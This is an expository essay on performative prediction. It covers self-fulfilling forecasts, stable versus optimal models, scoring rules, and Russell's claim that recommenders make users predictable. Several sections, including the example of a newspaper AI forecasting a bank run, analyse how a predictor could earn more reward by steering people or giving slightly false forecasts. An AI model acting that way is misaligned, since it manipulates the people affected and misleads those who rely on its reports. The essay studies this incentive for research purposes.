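# Can a predictor earn more reward by making people easier to predict?

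## The feedback loop and the question it raises

Performativity is the influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. An astronomer's forecast doesn't affect an eclipse, but a bank's forecast that a borrower will default may affect whether the borrower does, because the bank acts on it. An election forecast may also affect the result, because voters read it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey the subject in *Performative Prediction* and note that economists worked on it long before machine learning researchers did. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the population stays the same whichever model someone deploys. If predictions can change the population, a predictor can improve its score by fitting people as they are or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Whether changing people ever earns a predictor more over time, and whether any real system does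 it, are partly mathematical and partly empirical questions.

A video recommender is the simplest example. It estimates how likely each visitor is to click on each available video, and it puts the most likely ones at the top of the page. The visitor usually clicks on something near the top. The operator then compares the clicks with the estimates and trains the next version on the result. The recommender's choices have therefore shaped the data the operator uses to judge it.

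Three terms describe the scoring. The loss is a number for how far a prediction fell from what happened, and lower is better. The reward, in the simplest case, is the loss with its sign reversed. The cumulative reward is the sum of the rewards over all rounds, and it matters because a step that costs accuracy today may bring in more accuracy later. (Commercial recommenders mostly earn by the click and not by the accuracy of their click estimates, a difference that becomes important below.)

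### What makes a population easy to predict

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability q, and a forecaster announces a probability p. Score the forecast by squared error, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) depends only on the coin, so better forecasting cannot reduce it, and it is the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Here, a population's predictability means how small a loss the best possible predictor would have on it as it stands.

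Suppose a forecaster's average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The coin may have been 90/10 all along, and the forecaster, who used to announce 0.5, found this out. (Announcing 0.5 on a 90/10 coin gives an average loss of 0.16 + 0.09, which is also 0.25.) Or the coin may have been fair until something turned it into a 90/10 coin, and the forecaster kept up. The recorded losses are the same in both cases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it "learning" when a model fits the present population and "steering" when it moves the population. They show that both lower a model's performative risk, which is its expected loss on the population that results from deploying it.

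The floor also depends on what the predictor can observe. If half of all visitors always click and half never do, a forecaster who cannot tell them apart can do no better than guessing, while one who can tell them apart makes no errors. Better data can therefore greatly reduce the loss without anyone changing, so a rising score is weak evidence that people have changed.

### Can a public forecast come true?

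The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events because nobody hears of them, from public ones, which can. Public predictions can be self-fulfilling, like the recommender's, since ranking a video highly gets it more clicks. They can also be self-negating, as when a navigation service reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. A forecast that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies, while a forecast that a patient will return to hospital may prompt follow-up care that prevents the return.

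Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, considered this a fatal objection to economic forecasting. In his 1928 thesis, he argued that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and so made the forecast invalid. He thought the same problem applied to predictions about society in general.

Grunberg and Modigliani answered this in a 1954 paper on prices, as did Herbert Simon in a paper that year on election polls, which can draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate behind (an underdog effect). They argued that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. Let the response function R give the outcome that follows from each published forecast p, with forecasts and outcomes both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct public forecast is then a fixed point, a value of p where R(p) = p.

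For a single number, the proof needs only school calculus. Consider the gap R(p) − p between the outcome and the forecast. At p = 0 the gap cannot be negative, because no outcome lies below 0, and at p = 1 it cannot be positive, because no outcome lies above 1. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

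A hypothetical road illustrates the theorem. It jams on 80% of days when no forecast is published, but announcing a risk of a jam keeps some drivers away, so an announced risk of p changes the actual risk to R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecast is 80%, the road jams on 32% of days, and if the forecast is 32%, it jams on about 61%. A forecast of 50% is accurate, because the road then jams on 50% of days. This solves Morgenstern's problem, but publishing a forecast can make people less predictable as easily as more predictable. Here it raises the floor on the loss from 0.16 to 0.25.

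Self-fulfilling forecasts behave differently, since they may have several fixed points. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank rises with the announced chance, and forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would each be correct once announced. The expected loss is 0.09 at 10% and at 90%, and 0.25 at 50%. The theorem of 1954 gives no basis for choosing among the three. A forecaster who wants a low loss has a reason to avoid 50%, but no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though a run is far more likely at 90%.

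The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find the correct forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster has to know R to compute the fixed point, including how far people will believe the forecast. His own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. In a population of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of market exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

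*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes part of this difficulty. It proves that a forecaster who does not know how people react, and can only publish forecasts and observe the outcomes, can still efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average. This holds even if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, provided outcomes stay within bounds and the forecaster may choose forecasts partly at random. For example, drivers might ignore any announced risk of a jam below 50%, so that the road jams on 80% of days, but react strongly to a risk of 50% or more, so that it jams on 20%. No single announced risk would then match how often the road jams. But a forecaster who tosses a coin each day to choose between announcing 49% and 51% would be right on average, because the average forecast would be 50% and the road would jam on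 half of all days.

Perdomo stresses that a forecaster can be correct after publication and still perform poorly. He constructs a case in which a forecaster passes every test of agreement between forecasts and outcomes but explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its loss on the population it produces is at least as high as that of every model in the comparison. Being correct after publication therefore doesn't guarantee the lowest attainable loss, and steering is one way for a correct forecaster to reach it.

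### How a population becomes easier to predict

The most familiar way prediction gets easier is that people change their behaviour. Someone who used to watch a bit of everything settles into two or three channels, so their next click is easier to guess. Fybish and Susnjak, using Pagan and colleagues' classification, call this an individual feedback loop, in which a decision alters a person's characteristics and the next round of training uses the altered characteristics.

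The people who are hard to predict may also leave. Suppose a service has two equally large groups of users, one that clicks on a recommended item with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.5. The best attainable average loss is 0.17. If everyone in the less predictable group leaves, it drops to 0.09, although no individual has changed. In the review by Fybish and Susnjak, this corresponds to a sampling feedback loop, in which some groups shrink in the training data and in extreme cases vanish from it. The choice of reward makes a large difference here, because a reward for low average error rises when these users leave, while a reward for total clicks falls.

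Finally, acting on a prediction may determine the recorded outcome. In the starkest case, doctors withdraw treatment from a patient whom the model predicts will die, and the death is then recorded as a success for the model. The forecast came true because of how the hospital used it, not because patients changed their habits or left the sample before the forecast.

However, a self-fulfilling prediction does not always make people more predictable. Suppose a bank classes a borrower as risky and charges a higher interest rate, which raises the chance of default from 10% to 30%. The prediction has helped cause the outcome it warned of, but the lowest expected loss a predictor can achieve has risen from 0.09 to 0.21. Greater predictability is also not always bad for the people concerned. If a follow-up visit lowers a patient's chance of returning to hospital from 50% to 10%, the patient is both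 healthier and easier to predict.

### Russell's claim about recommenders

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have made a much stronger claim about loops of this kind. Its best-known proponent is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that a social media algorithm would get the most clicks by changing people's preferences, rather than by showing them what they like. "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," he wrote, in a passage that the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes at length. He reasoned that the system can supply a more predictable user with items that the user will probably click. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more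 predictable in this respect.

Russell (2023) repeated the claim in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, telling a United States Senate forum that recommenders gradually modify people's preferences and personalities to turn them into "more predictable consumers of content". *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) described a related danger, that a machine might change a person's preferences until they are "easier to satisfy". Being easy to satisfy is different from being predictable. A visitor who likes nearly everything is easy to satisfy, even if nobody can predict which of two good videos they will pick. Predictability also doesn't guarantee clicks, since a visitor who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. A system rewarded for clicks therefore benefits from predictability only when it helps the system find something the person will click on.

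*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* argues that present systems probably don't behave as Russell describes, though a sufficiently sophisticated one would. According to the post, changing people is hard, so any resulting gain in predictive accuracy would be too small to distinguish from noise, and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already want to click. The post also distinguishes changes in preferences from changes in information. A viewer who discovers a new channel and watches its next ten videos has become easier to predict, but the viewer's tastes may not have changed.

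There is a further difficulty, and to my mind it is the more serious one for anyone who wants to test the claim.

Extreme political items may attract clicks as soon as they appear. If so, training on clicks would favour them even if they didn't change viewers' opinions or predictability. Finding a recommender full of extreme content and an audience that has grown more extreme and more predictable therefore doesn't show that the system promotes such content because of its effect on the audience. Three claims each need their own evidence: that predictions change a population, that the change makes the population more predictable, and that training selected the predictor for causing the change.

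### Five conditions

Steering raises a predictor's reward, and a trained system comes to practise it, only if all of the following hold.

1. Predictions change outcomes. Someone must read the forecast or act on it, and the outcome must respond.

2. The populations within the predictor's reach differ in predictability. If every forecast it could publish leads to a population with the same floor on the loss, there is nothing to gain by moving people from one to another.

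3. The gain exceeds the accuracy given up to get it. Suppose an event has an even chance if nobody forecasts it, and a forecaster announces 90%. If the announcement raises the true chance to 85%, the expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.13. If it raises the chance only to 60%, the loss climbs to 0.33, and the forecaster would have done better to stay quiet. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses a related bargain, in which a decision-maker reacts to a forecast and the forecaster trades bias against variance. With squared error and a reaction that the forecaster can anticipate perfectly, the best forecast is unbiased. With an uncertain reaction it is generally biased.

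4. The gain enters what training selects on. A recommender trained only on the next click gets no credit for a change in taste that pays off next month. Even within a single round, the designer can leave the effect of the forecast out of the calculation. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes a set-up in which the predictor ends at a forecast that comes true but does not optimize which one, so that the choice depends on where training started and on the details of the search.

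5. The system can find the strategy. A reward for steering has no effect on a learner that never tries the relevant actions, or that cannot connect them with a benefit that arrives much later and amid a great deal of noise. Krueger and co-authors have studied in simulation which learning algorithms manage it.

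## How feedback changes what the predictor is optimizing

Training is a search for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed set of records. If people react to predictions, the model that best fits those records may not have the lowest loss once it is in use. Most mathematical work on this problem uses the framework from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020).

The framework represents a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A record z contains a person's features (what the model can observe about them) and the outcome. The distribution map D takes each model to D(θ), the distribution of records that results from deploying it. D extends the response function from one forecast to a whole model, and from one outcome to a whole population. A bank's credit model, for example, may change features as well as outcomes, because applicants rearrange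 their finances to get a better score. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), people in the basic framework respond to each model as if it were the first ever deployed.

Let Risk(θ, φ) be the expected loss of model θ on the population that model φ produces. In this notation, the performative risk of θ is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, θ).

Changing θ therefore changes two things at once, the predictions and the people they are about.

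### The part of the loss that training leaves out

Suppose model φ is in use and its operator is thinking of replacing it with θ. Adding and subtracting the same quantity gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, φ) + [Risk(θ, θ) − Risk(θ, φ)].

Risk(θ, φ) is the learning term, and the bracket is the steering term, the change in the new model's loss when the population reacts to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the equation a tautology, but it separates out the part of the performative risk that an operator can estimate from existing data. Those data all come from D(φ), so the operator can estimate the learning term for any θ by comparing that model's predictions with the recorded outcomes. The steering term also depends on outcomes that nobody has observed yet.

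The same omission occurs inside a training run. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. The calculation of that direction holds the records constant, so it omits the slight change in the population that a small change in θ would cause.

A small example shows what is lost. Imagine a utility that forecasts how far tomorrow's electricity demand will depart from normal, and publishes a number t between 0 and 1. Demand departs from normal by 0 on average, whatever the utility publishes. But a larger announced departure makes big customers keep more closely to their schedules, so the variance of the outcome is 1 − t. Under squared error, the performative risk is the square of the forecaster's error plus the variance:

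PR(t) = t² + 1 − t.

The honest forecast, t = 0, has a performative risk of 1. A forecast of 0.5 is wrong on average, but its performative risk is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and no forecast has a lower one. On the population that the honest forecast produced, t = 0.5 would have had a loss of 1.25, from an error of 0.25 and a variance of 1. Its performative risk is lower because steering reduces the variance by 0.5. An operator who tested the two forecasts on past records would see a loss of 1 for the honest forecast and 1.25 for the other, and would keep the honest one.

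Suppose the utility publishes 0.5 anyway and later retrains. The new records have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, so a forecast of 0 has a loss of 0.5 on them, compared with 0.75 for the forecast in use. Retraining therefore returns to t = 0, but customers respond to the new forecast, and the variance and the loss both rise to 1. The mean is 0 whatever the utility publishes, so retraining leads to t = 0 from any starting point.

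Making demand fully predictable doesn't minimize the forecaster's loss either. At t = 1 the variance is zero and demand is always exactly normal, but the forecast is wrong by 1 every time, so the loss is again 1. The gain also depends heavily on the strength of the reaction. If the variance were 1 − kt, with k between 0 and 1, the best forecast would be k/2 and would lower the loss by k²/4. This reduction is 0.25 at k = 1 but only 0.0025 at k = 0.1.

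The steering term can be negative even when people have not become more predictable. Suppose an outcome always has a variance of 1, and its mean is 1 + t/2 when the forecaster publishes t. If the forecast goes from 0 to 2, the mean goes from 1 to 2. The new forecast would have had a loss of 2 on the old population and has a loss of 1 on the new one, so the steering term is −1. The population's mean has moved closer to the new forecast, but the lowest attainable loss is still 1, so the population is no easier to forecast. Steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense includes both moving people toward the forecast and making them easier to forecast, but only a fall in the lowest attainable loss is evidence of greater predictability.

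### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively optimal if no available model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the population it produces, which means that

Risk(θ, θ) ≤ Risk(θ′, θ) for every available model θ′.

In the electricity example, t = 0 is stable and t = 0.5 is optimal.

An operator can test whether a model is stable by training a new one on current records and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Current records can't show whether the model is optimal, because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, that requires comparing it with every other model, each tested on the population that model would produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears nothing that contradicts them.

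Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. This version fills in numbers and leaves out their mirror-image group. The coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecaster announces 50%, and each further ten points on the forecast add 2.5 points to the chance of heads. A forecaster who starts at 70% sees heads 75% of the time, raises the forecast to 75%, and then sees heads 76.25% of the time. Repeated updates converge on about 76.7%, where forecast and frequency agree and the loss is 0.179. The optimal forecast is 90%, although heads then comes up only 80% of the time. Its loss is 0.17, of which 0.16 comes from the coin's randomness and 0.01 from overstating the chance of heads.

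The coin became more predictable under plain retraining too. The lowest attainable loss was 0.21 when the forecaster announced 50%, and it is 0.179 at the stable forecast. The retraining procedure did not reward this change. The forecaster followed the frequencies, and because the coin was self-fulfilling, it happened to move away from 50%. Only a procedure that accounts for the forecast's effect would move the forecast the rest of the way, from 76.7% to 90%.

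### Where retraining ends

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if people react weakly enough. Their condition involves three quantities.

- The sensitivity ε limits the reaction. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, their populations are at most εd apart. The distance between populations is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move records to turn one population into the other.
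- The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. A high γ means that the data determine the best model firmly.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a record changes by one unit.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Replacing one model with another at distance d moves the population by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the best model then moves by at most (εβ/γ)d. When ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

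For a forecast of a single number under squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that outcomes move less than the forecast. The coin has a ratio of 0.25, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance. The hypothetical road that jams less often when drivers expect a jam has a ratio of 0.6, so its retrained forecasts swing above and below the accurate 50% by less each time and settle there. In this case the operator could not have published a better forecast, because moving it away from 50% would increase its error by more than it reduced the road's unpredictability.

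If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Such sudden reactions occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off get extra help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

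Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the operator choose at random among the models it has deployed. Their result applies to "no-regret" algorithms, which keep updating the model so that, over many rounds, their average loss comes close to that of the best single model on the same records. Gradient descent is one such algorithm when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. An even mixture of the deployed models approaches stability as the rounds go on, for any distribution map. Results of this kind require convexity, since *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) constructs a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4.

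These results widen the range of cases in which training settles, but they don't give the predictor an incentive to steer people. Regret compares the deployed models with an alternative on the records that the deployed models produced, so it leaves out any accuracy the alternative would have gained by making people more predictable.

How much worse than optimal can a stable model be? Perdomo and colleagues limit the distance between them. Let d be that distance, and let L be the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. On the stable model's population, the optimal model has a higher loss, by at least γd²/2. Deploying it moves the population by at most εd, which lowers its loss by at most Lεd. For the optimal model to come out ahead, steering must repay what it lost in fit, so γd²/2 can be no more than Lεd. Hence

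d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

When the reaction is weak and the loss changes slowly, the stable and optimal models are close together. But Miller and colleagues show that the bound on their distance can be too loose to be informative. In a version of their example with simple numbers, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is always z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The performative risk is then −θ²/4, which is lowest at the two ends and highest at 0. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so an operator who starts at the optimum θ = 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and gradually toward 0. Each new model is the best fit to the latest records but has a higher performative risk than the model it replaced. The bound allows a distance of 1.5, although no model in this example is more than 1 away from the stable model at 0.

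This example satisfies the condition for retraining to converge, so retraining can converge to a bad result. However, the example provides little evidence about predictability, because the outcome follows exactly from θ and the loss does not measure forecasting error. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026), which studies models trained to withstand errors in the estimated population, similarly concludes that the gap between stable and optimal models is a property of the problem and does not depend on the algorithm.

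Perdomo (2025) gives an example in which the forecast affects how predictable an event is, and a calibrated forecaster (one whose forecasts agree with observed frequencies) explains none of the variation in outcomes. There is only one kind of event, and there are no features. If the forecaster announces a probability p of one half or less, the true probability is p + 0.01, and if p is more than one half, it is p − 0.01. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure very slightly above it passes every calibration test that does not depend on abrupt jumps in the forecast. This forecaster's loss is about 0.25, practically the highest of any predictor, whereas announcing 0% or 100% would have given a loss of 0.01.

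Perdomo also proved that, for binary outcomes, a predictor calibrated in a sufficiently strong sense is performatively stable under squared error. Algorithms that aim for calibration therefore lead to stability, but a stable predictor can produce the worst available population.

Ordinary retraining leads to the same result. Suppose the forecaster starts by announcing 0%. The event happens 1% of the time, so the next forecast is 1%, after which the event happens 2% of the time. After fifty rounds the forecast is 50%, and from then on it alternates between 50% and 51%. By correcting a small error at each step, the forecaster has turned an event that almost never happened into one that happens about half the time. Retraining made the coin in the earlier example more predictable, but it makes this event less predictable. The direction of the change depends on how people react to the forecast,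 so a retrained model's effect on predictability is not evidence of what training rewarded.

### How much steering can gain

A predictor that hardly affects people has little to gain from steering them. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives a measurable limit on that gain by defining a firm's performative power, P, as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by deploying any of its available models. If a platform's most influential model would change viewing time by an average of ten minutes per person, the platform's performative power over viewing time is ten minutes.

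A firm can fit a model to the data it already has, or it can choose the model with the lowest loss after people have reacted. The performative risk of the fitted model exceeds that of the optimal model by at most 4LP, where L again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Each population within the firm's reach is at most P from the present one, so any two are at most 2P apart. Judging either model on the wrong population can therefore misstate its loss by at most 2LP, and the two errors together add up to at most 4LP.

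For a platform that predicts whether people will click, and affects only whether they click, L is 1 under squared error. If none of its models would change more than one click in a hundred, steering can lower its loss by at most 0.04. The best possible predictor's loss on such a task is never above 0.25, so a reduction of 0.04 would still be noticeable. But a firm with high power may gain nothing from steering, because it may be able to change people a great deal without being able to make them more predictable.

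Hardt and colleagues describe how a video platform could use such power to reward creators for making consistent videos, so that their audiences become easier to predict. Competition limits a platform's power to do this. In one of their models, people adapt to get a favourable decision and can choose between two firms offering the same service, and at equilibrium neither firm has any performative power. In another, firms share the population evenly, and the equilibrium approaches a stable model as the number of firms grows. If the same firms colluded, they would choose an optimal model instead. A monopolist that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power. Steering is therefore most profitable for a dominant platform that personalizes what it shows, and several of the largest recommenders fit that description better than they fit the competitive case.

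### Learning from people who have already reacted

An operator usually observes only a sample, such as the users in a trial, and wants to know how a model will do with everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what an operator can learn from a sample when the people in it have reacted to the model and the wider population will also react, perhaps differently. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true and the wider population makes them false. For example, drivers in San Francisco might trust a navigation app and follow its forecasts, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite. A trial in San Francisco would then make the app look accurate even though its forecasts would fail in the rest of the region.

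Their upper bounds on this kind of error grow with the share of the sample that changed in response to predictions, because data from people become less informative about everyone else as the model changes them more. If people react strongly enough to the predictions, the bound grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with German employment records. They imagine a job centre that predicts who will stay unemployed and sends people at high risk to training courses. Of the 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature 14 days later, and the researchers count them as the people who responded. With 95% confidence, the model's loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by no more than 0.3. Of that, 0.01 comes from the limited sample size and 0.29 from the 3% who changed.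 On their logarithmic scale, a forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of about 0.69, so 0.3 is a wide margin. However, it is a worst-case limit, not an observed error. The records don't include actual predictions, and Rodemann and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration.

Retraining on people who have reacted is still useful. By their analysis, the original model has the tightest guarantee, but the later samples help the operator estimate how many people in the population will respond. This is an obstacle for an operator that wants to steer people, because a low loss in a trial could mean that the model made people more predictable, or only that the people in the trial went along with it.

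### Procedures that can reach the optimum

Some procedures do take account of steering. Hardt and colleagues mention A/B testing, in which a firm deploys different models to separate groups and compares the results. In the electricity example, suppose one region receives the forecast 0 and another receives 0.5, and customers respond only to their own region's forecast. The observed losses are 1 and 0.75, so the utility picks 0.5, the dishonest forecast. Nobody at the utility needs to know why that model did better. Both models may have come from ordinary training, since the selection happens later, when the utility compares results after people have reacted.

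Miller and colleagues study methods for finding the optimum. The simplest method deploys slightly different models, records each model's loss on the population that model produces, and moves towards the lower losses. This reaches the optimum if the performative risk is convex, as it is in the electricity example, where an operator who tried 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would see the loss fall until 0.5. For a model with many parameters, the method usually needs a very large number of deployments. Miller and colleagues therefore propose a faster method for cases where the population shifts in a simple way. It first estimates the distribution map and then calculates the best model from that estimate.

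Convexity is a strong requirement. Miller and colleagues prove that it holds when the sensitivity is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining to converge, and the distribution map meets a further condition. It also holds in some special cases, no matter how strongly people react. One is a model of elections in which forecasting a large margin discourages people from voting and so shifts the result. In that model, the forecast changes the average result but not the random variation around it, so the optimal forecaster gains nothing from making voters more predictable.

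Russell's argument that a recommender gets the most clicks by changing its users is a claim about the optimum. The mathematics supports the general idea, since minimizing performative risk can require a forecaster to give up accuracy to make people more predictable. But a real system may not reach that optimum. The convergence results for ordinary retraining show that it reaches stable models, which are not necessarily optimal. The results for optimal models apply to methods designed to find them, under conditions that a commercial recommender may not meet. None of these theorems shows that an arbitrary training procedure reaches an optimum that depends on steering.

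## Probability forecasts and the pull towards certain outcomes

The incentive to steer is easiest to study when a forecaster announces the probability of a single event. An operator who wants honest probabilities usually pays or trains the forecaster with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score when the forecaster announces the true probability. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, and strictly proper if the two are equal only when p = q.

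Two strictly proper rules are in common use. Suppose a forecaster reports probability p for an event whose true probability is q. The quadratic score is the squared error with its sign reversed, so its expected value is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Reversing the sign of a score gives a loss, and the logarithmic loss is the one developers minimize when they train a large language model to predict text. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected loss of 0.21 under the quadratic rule and 0.61 under the logarithmic one. Saying 90% raises these to 0.25 and 0.76.

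Neither rule guarantees honesty if announcing p changes q. John McCarthy excluded that case in a 1956 paper on scoring by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote his assumption and then drop it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Most of the literature on honest forecasting still depends on that assumption, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out.

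### Why the extremes score best

Suppose the forecaster always announces the same p while the true probability q varies. The expected score is the average of the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by q and 1 − q, so its graph against q is a straight line. Each possible forecast has its own line. An honest forecaster gets the value of the highest line at q, so the honest score, G(q) = S(q, q), follows the upper edge of these lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, or bowl-shaped. For the quadratic score, G(q) = −q(1 − q), which is −0.25 at q = 0.5 and rises to 0 at q = 0 and q = 1.

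At a fixed point the forecast is correct after publication, so its expected score is G(p). Because G is convex, a fixed point between two others can't score higher than both. Under a strictly proper rule, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore always the lowest or the highest. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are symmetric between an event and its opposite, so G is lowest at 50% and the best-scoring fixed point is the one closest to 0% or 100%. Under an asymmetric rule, G may be lowest elsewhere, and a fixed point of 50% could score higher than one of 5%.

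Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate the choice with a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces p, the probability of a run becomes

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

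This function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The losses in the table are new calculations from their formula.

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Squared loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 | infinite |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.061 | 0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | infinite |

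Among the fixed points, 60% is the worst choice, and the other two tie exactly, as they did in the simpler bank run of the first section.

The tie disappears once the forecaster may announce any probability. Under squared error, the best forecast is then a 100% chance of a run. This is slightly false, since a run happens 94.6% of the time after that announcement, but the exaggeration accounts for only 0.003 of the 0.054 loss. The other 0.051 comes from the remaining unpredictability, which is 0.09 at the honest forecast of 90%. The slightly false forecast therefore has a lower loss because it makes the bank more predictable.

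Announcing a 0% chance of a run also scores better than announcing any fixed point, but worse than announcing 100%. The best low forecast is about 3%, which leads to a run 8.2% of the time and gives an average penalty of 0.078. Announcing 100% scores better because, in this formula, readers' reactions pull the chance of a run further from an announcement of 0% than from one of 100%. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, the forecaster would do best to announce that the bank is safe. A forecaster who wants only a good score doesn't care whether there is a run, so a small change in how readers react can decide whether the bank survives.

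The logarithmic score rules out announcing certainty, because the loss is infinite if the forecaster turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. The best forecast is about 97%, with a loss of 0.252, while the best low forecast, between 5% and 6%, has a loss of 0.301. The high forecast is wrong by three percentage points, which is a large error relative to the bank's chance of avoiding a run. A depositor reading the forecast would think that chance was 3%, when it was more than 6%.

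### The best forecast is almost never accurate

The quadratic score shows why exaggeration pays. If the forecaster raises p slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

2(R(p) − p) + R′(p)(2p − 1),

where R′ is the slope of the response function, the amount by which the outcome moves for each unit of movement in the forecast. The first term rewards moving the forecast towards the probability that results from it. The second comes from the forecast's effect on that probability, and for a self-fulfilling forecast it rewards moving away from 50%.

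At a fixed point the first term is zero. The second is zero only if the fixed point is exactly 50% or the response happens to be flat there. Otherwise the forecaster can improve the score by moving a little away from the truth. The two incentives balance where

p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½),

unless the forecast reaches 0% or 100% first. The coin from the previous section fits this equation. Its slope was 0.25 and its optimal forecast was 90%, so the error should be 0.25 × 0.4, or ten percentage points, and the coin did indeed land heads 80% of the time.

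Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule doesn't help in general. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point other than complete certainty, they construct a response function that has only that fixed point, yet gives a different forecast a higher score. In this construction, the outcome's probability changes less than the forecast does, so the problem can arise even when people react mildly and only one forecast would be self-fulfilling.

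They also show how common such cases are. Suppose the score is smooth and the response function is drawn at random from a smooth distribution that gives zero probability to any exact value or slope. Then, with probability one, no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both optimal and accurate. If nobody reads the forecast, the response function has a slope of exactly zero everywhere, and this case has zero probability under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem therefore applies to forecasts already known to have some influence, and it doesn't show how large the error will be.

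The upper bounds on the optimal forecast's error depend on L, the steepest slope of the response function. Under squared error with two outcomes, the optimal forecast is wrong by at most L times its distance from 50%, and so by at most L/2. The logarithmic score has a tighter limit, about 0.22L. The original bounds use a different measure of distance, and the figures here are converted to probabilities. If L is below 1, the distance from the optimal forecast to the only fixed point is at most L/(1 − L) times the forecast's distance from 50%.

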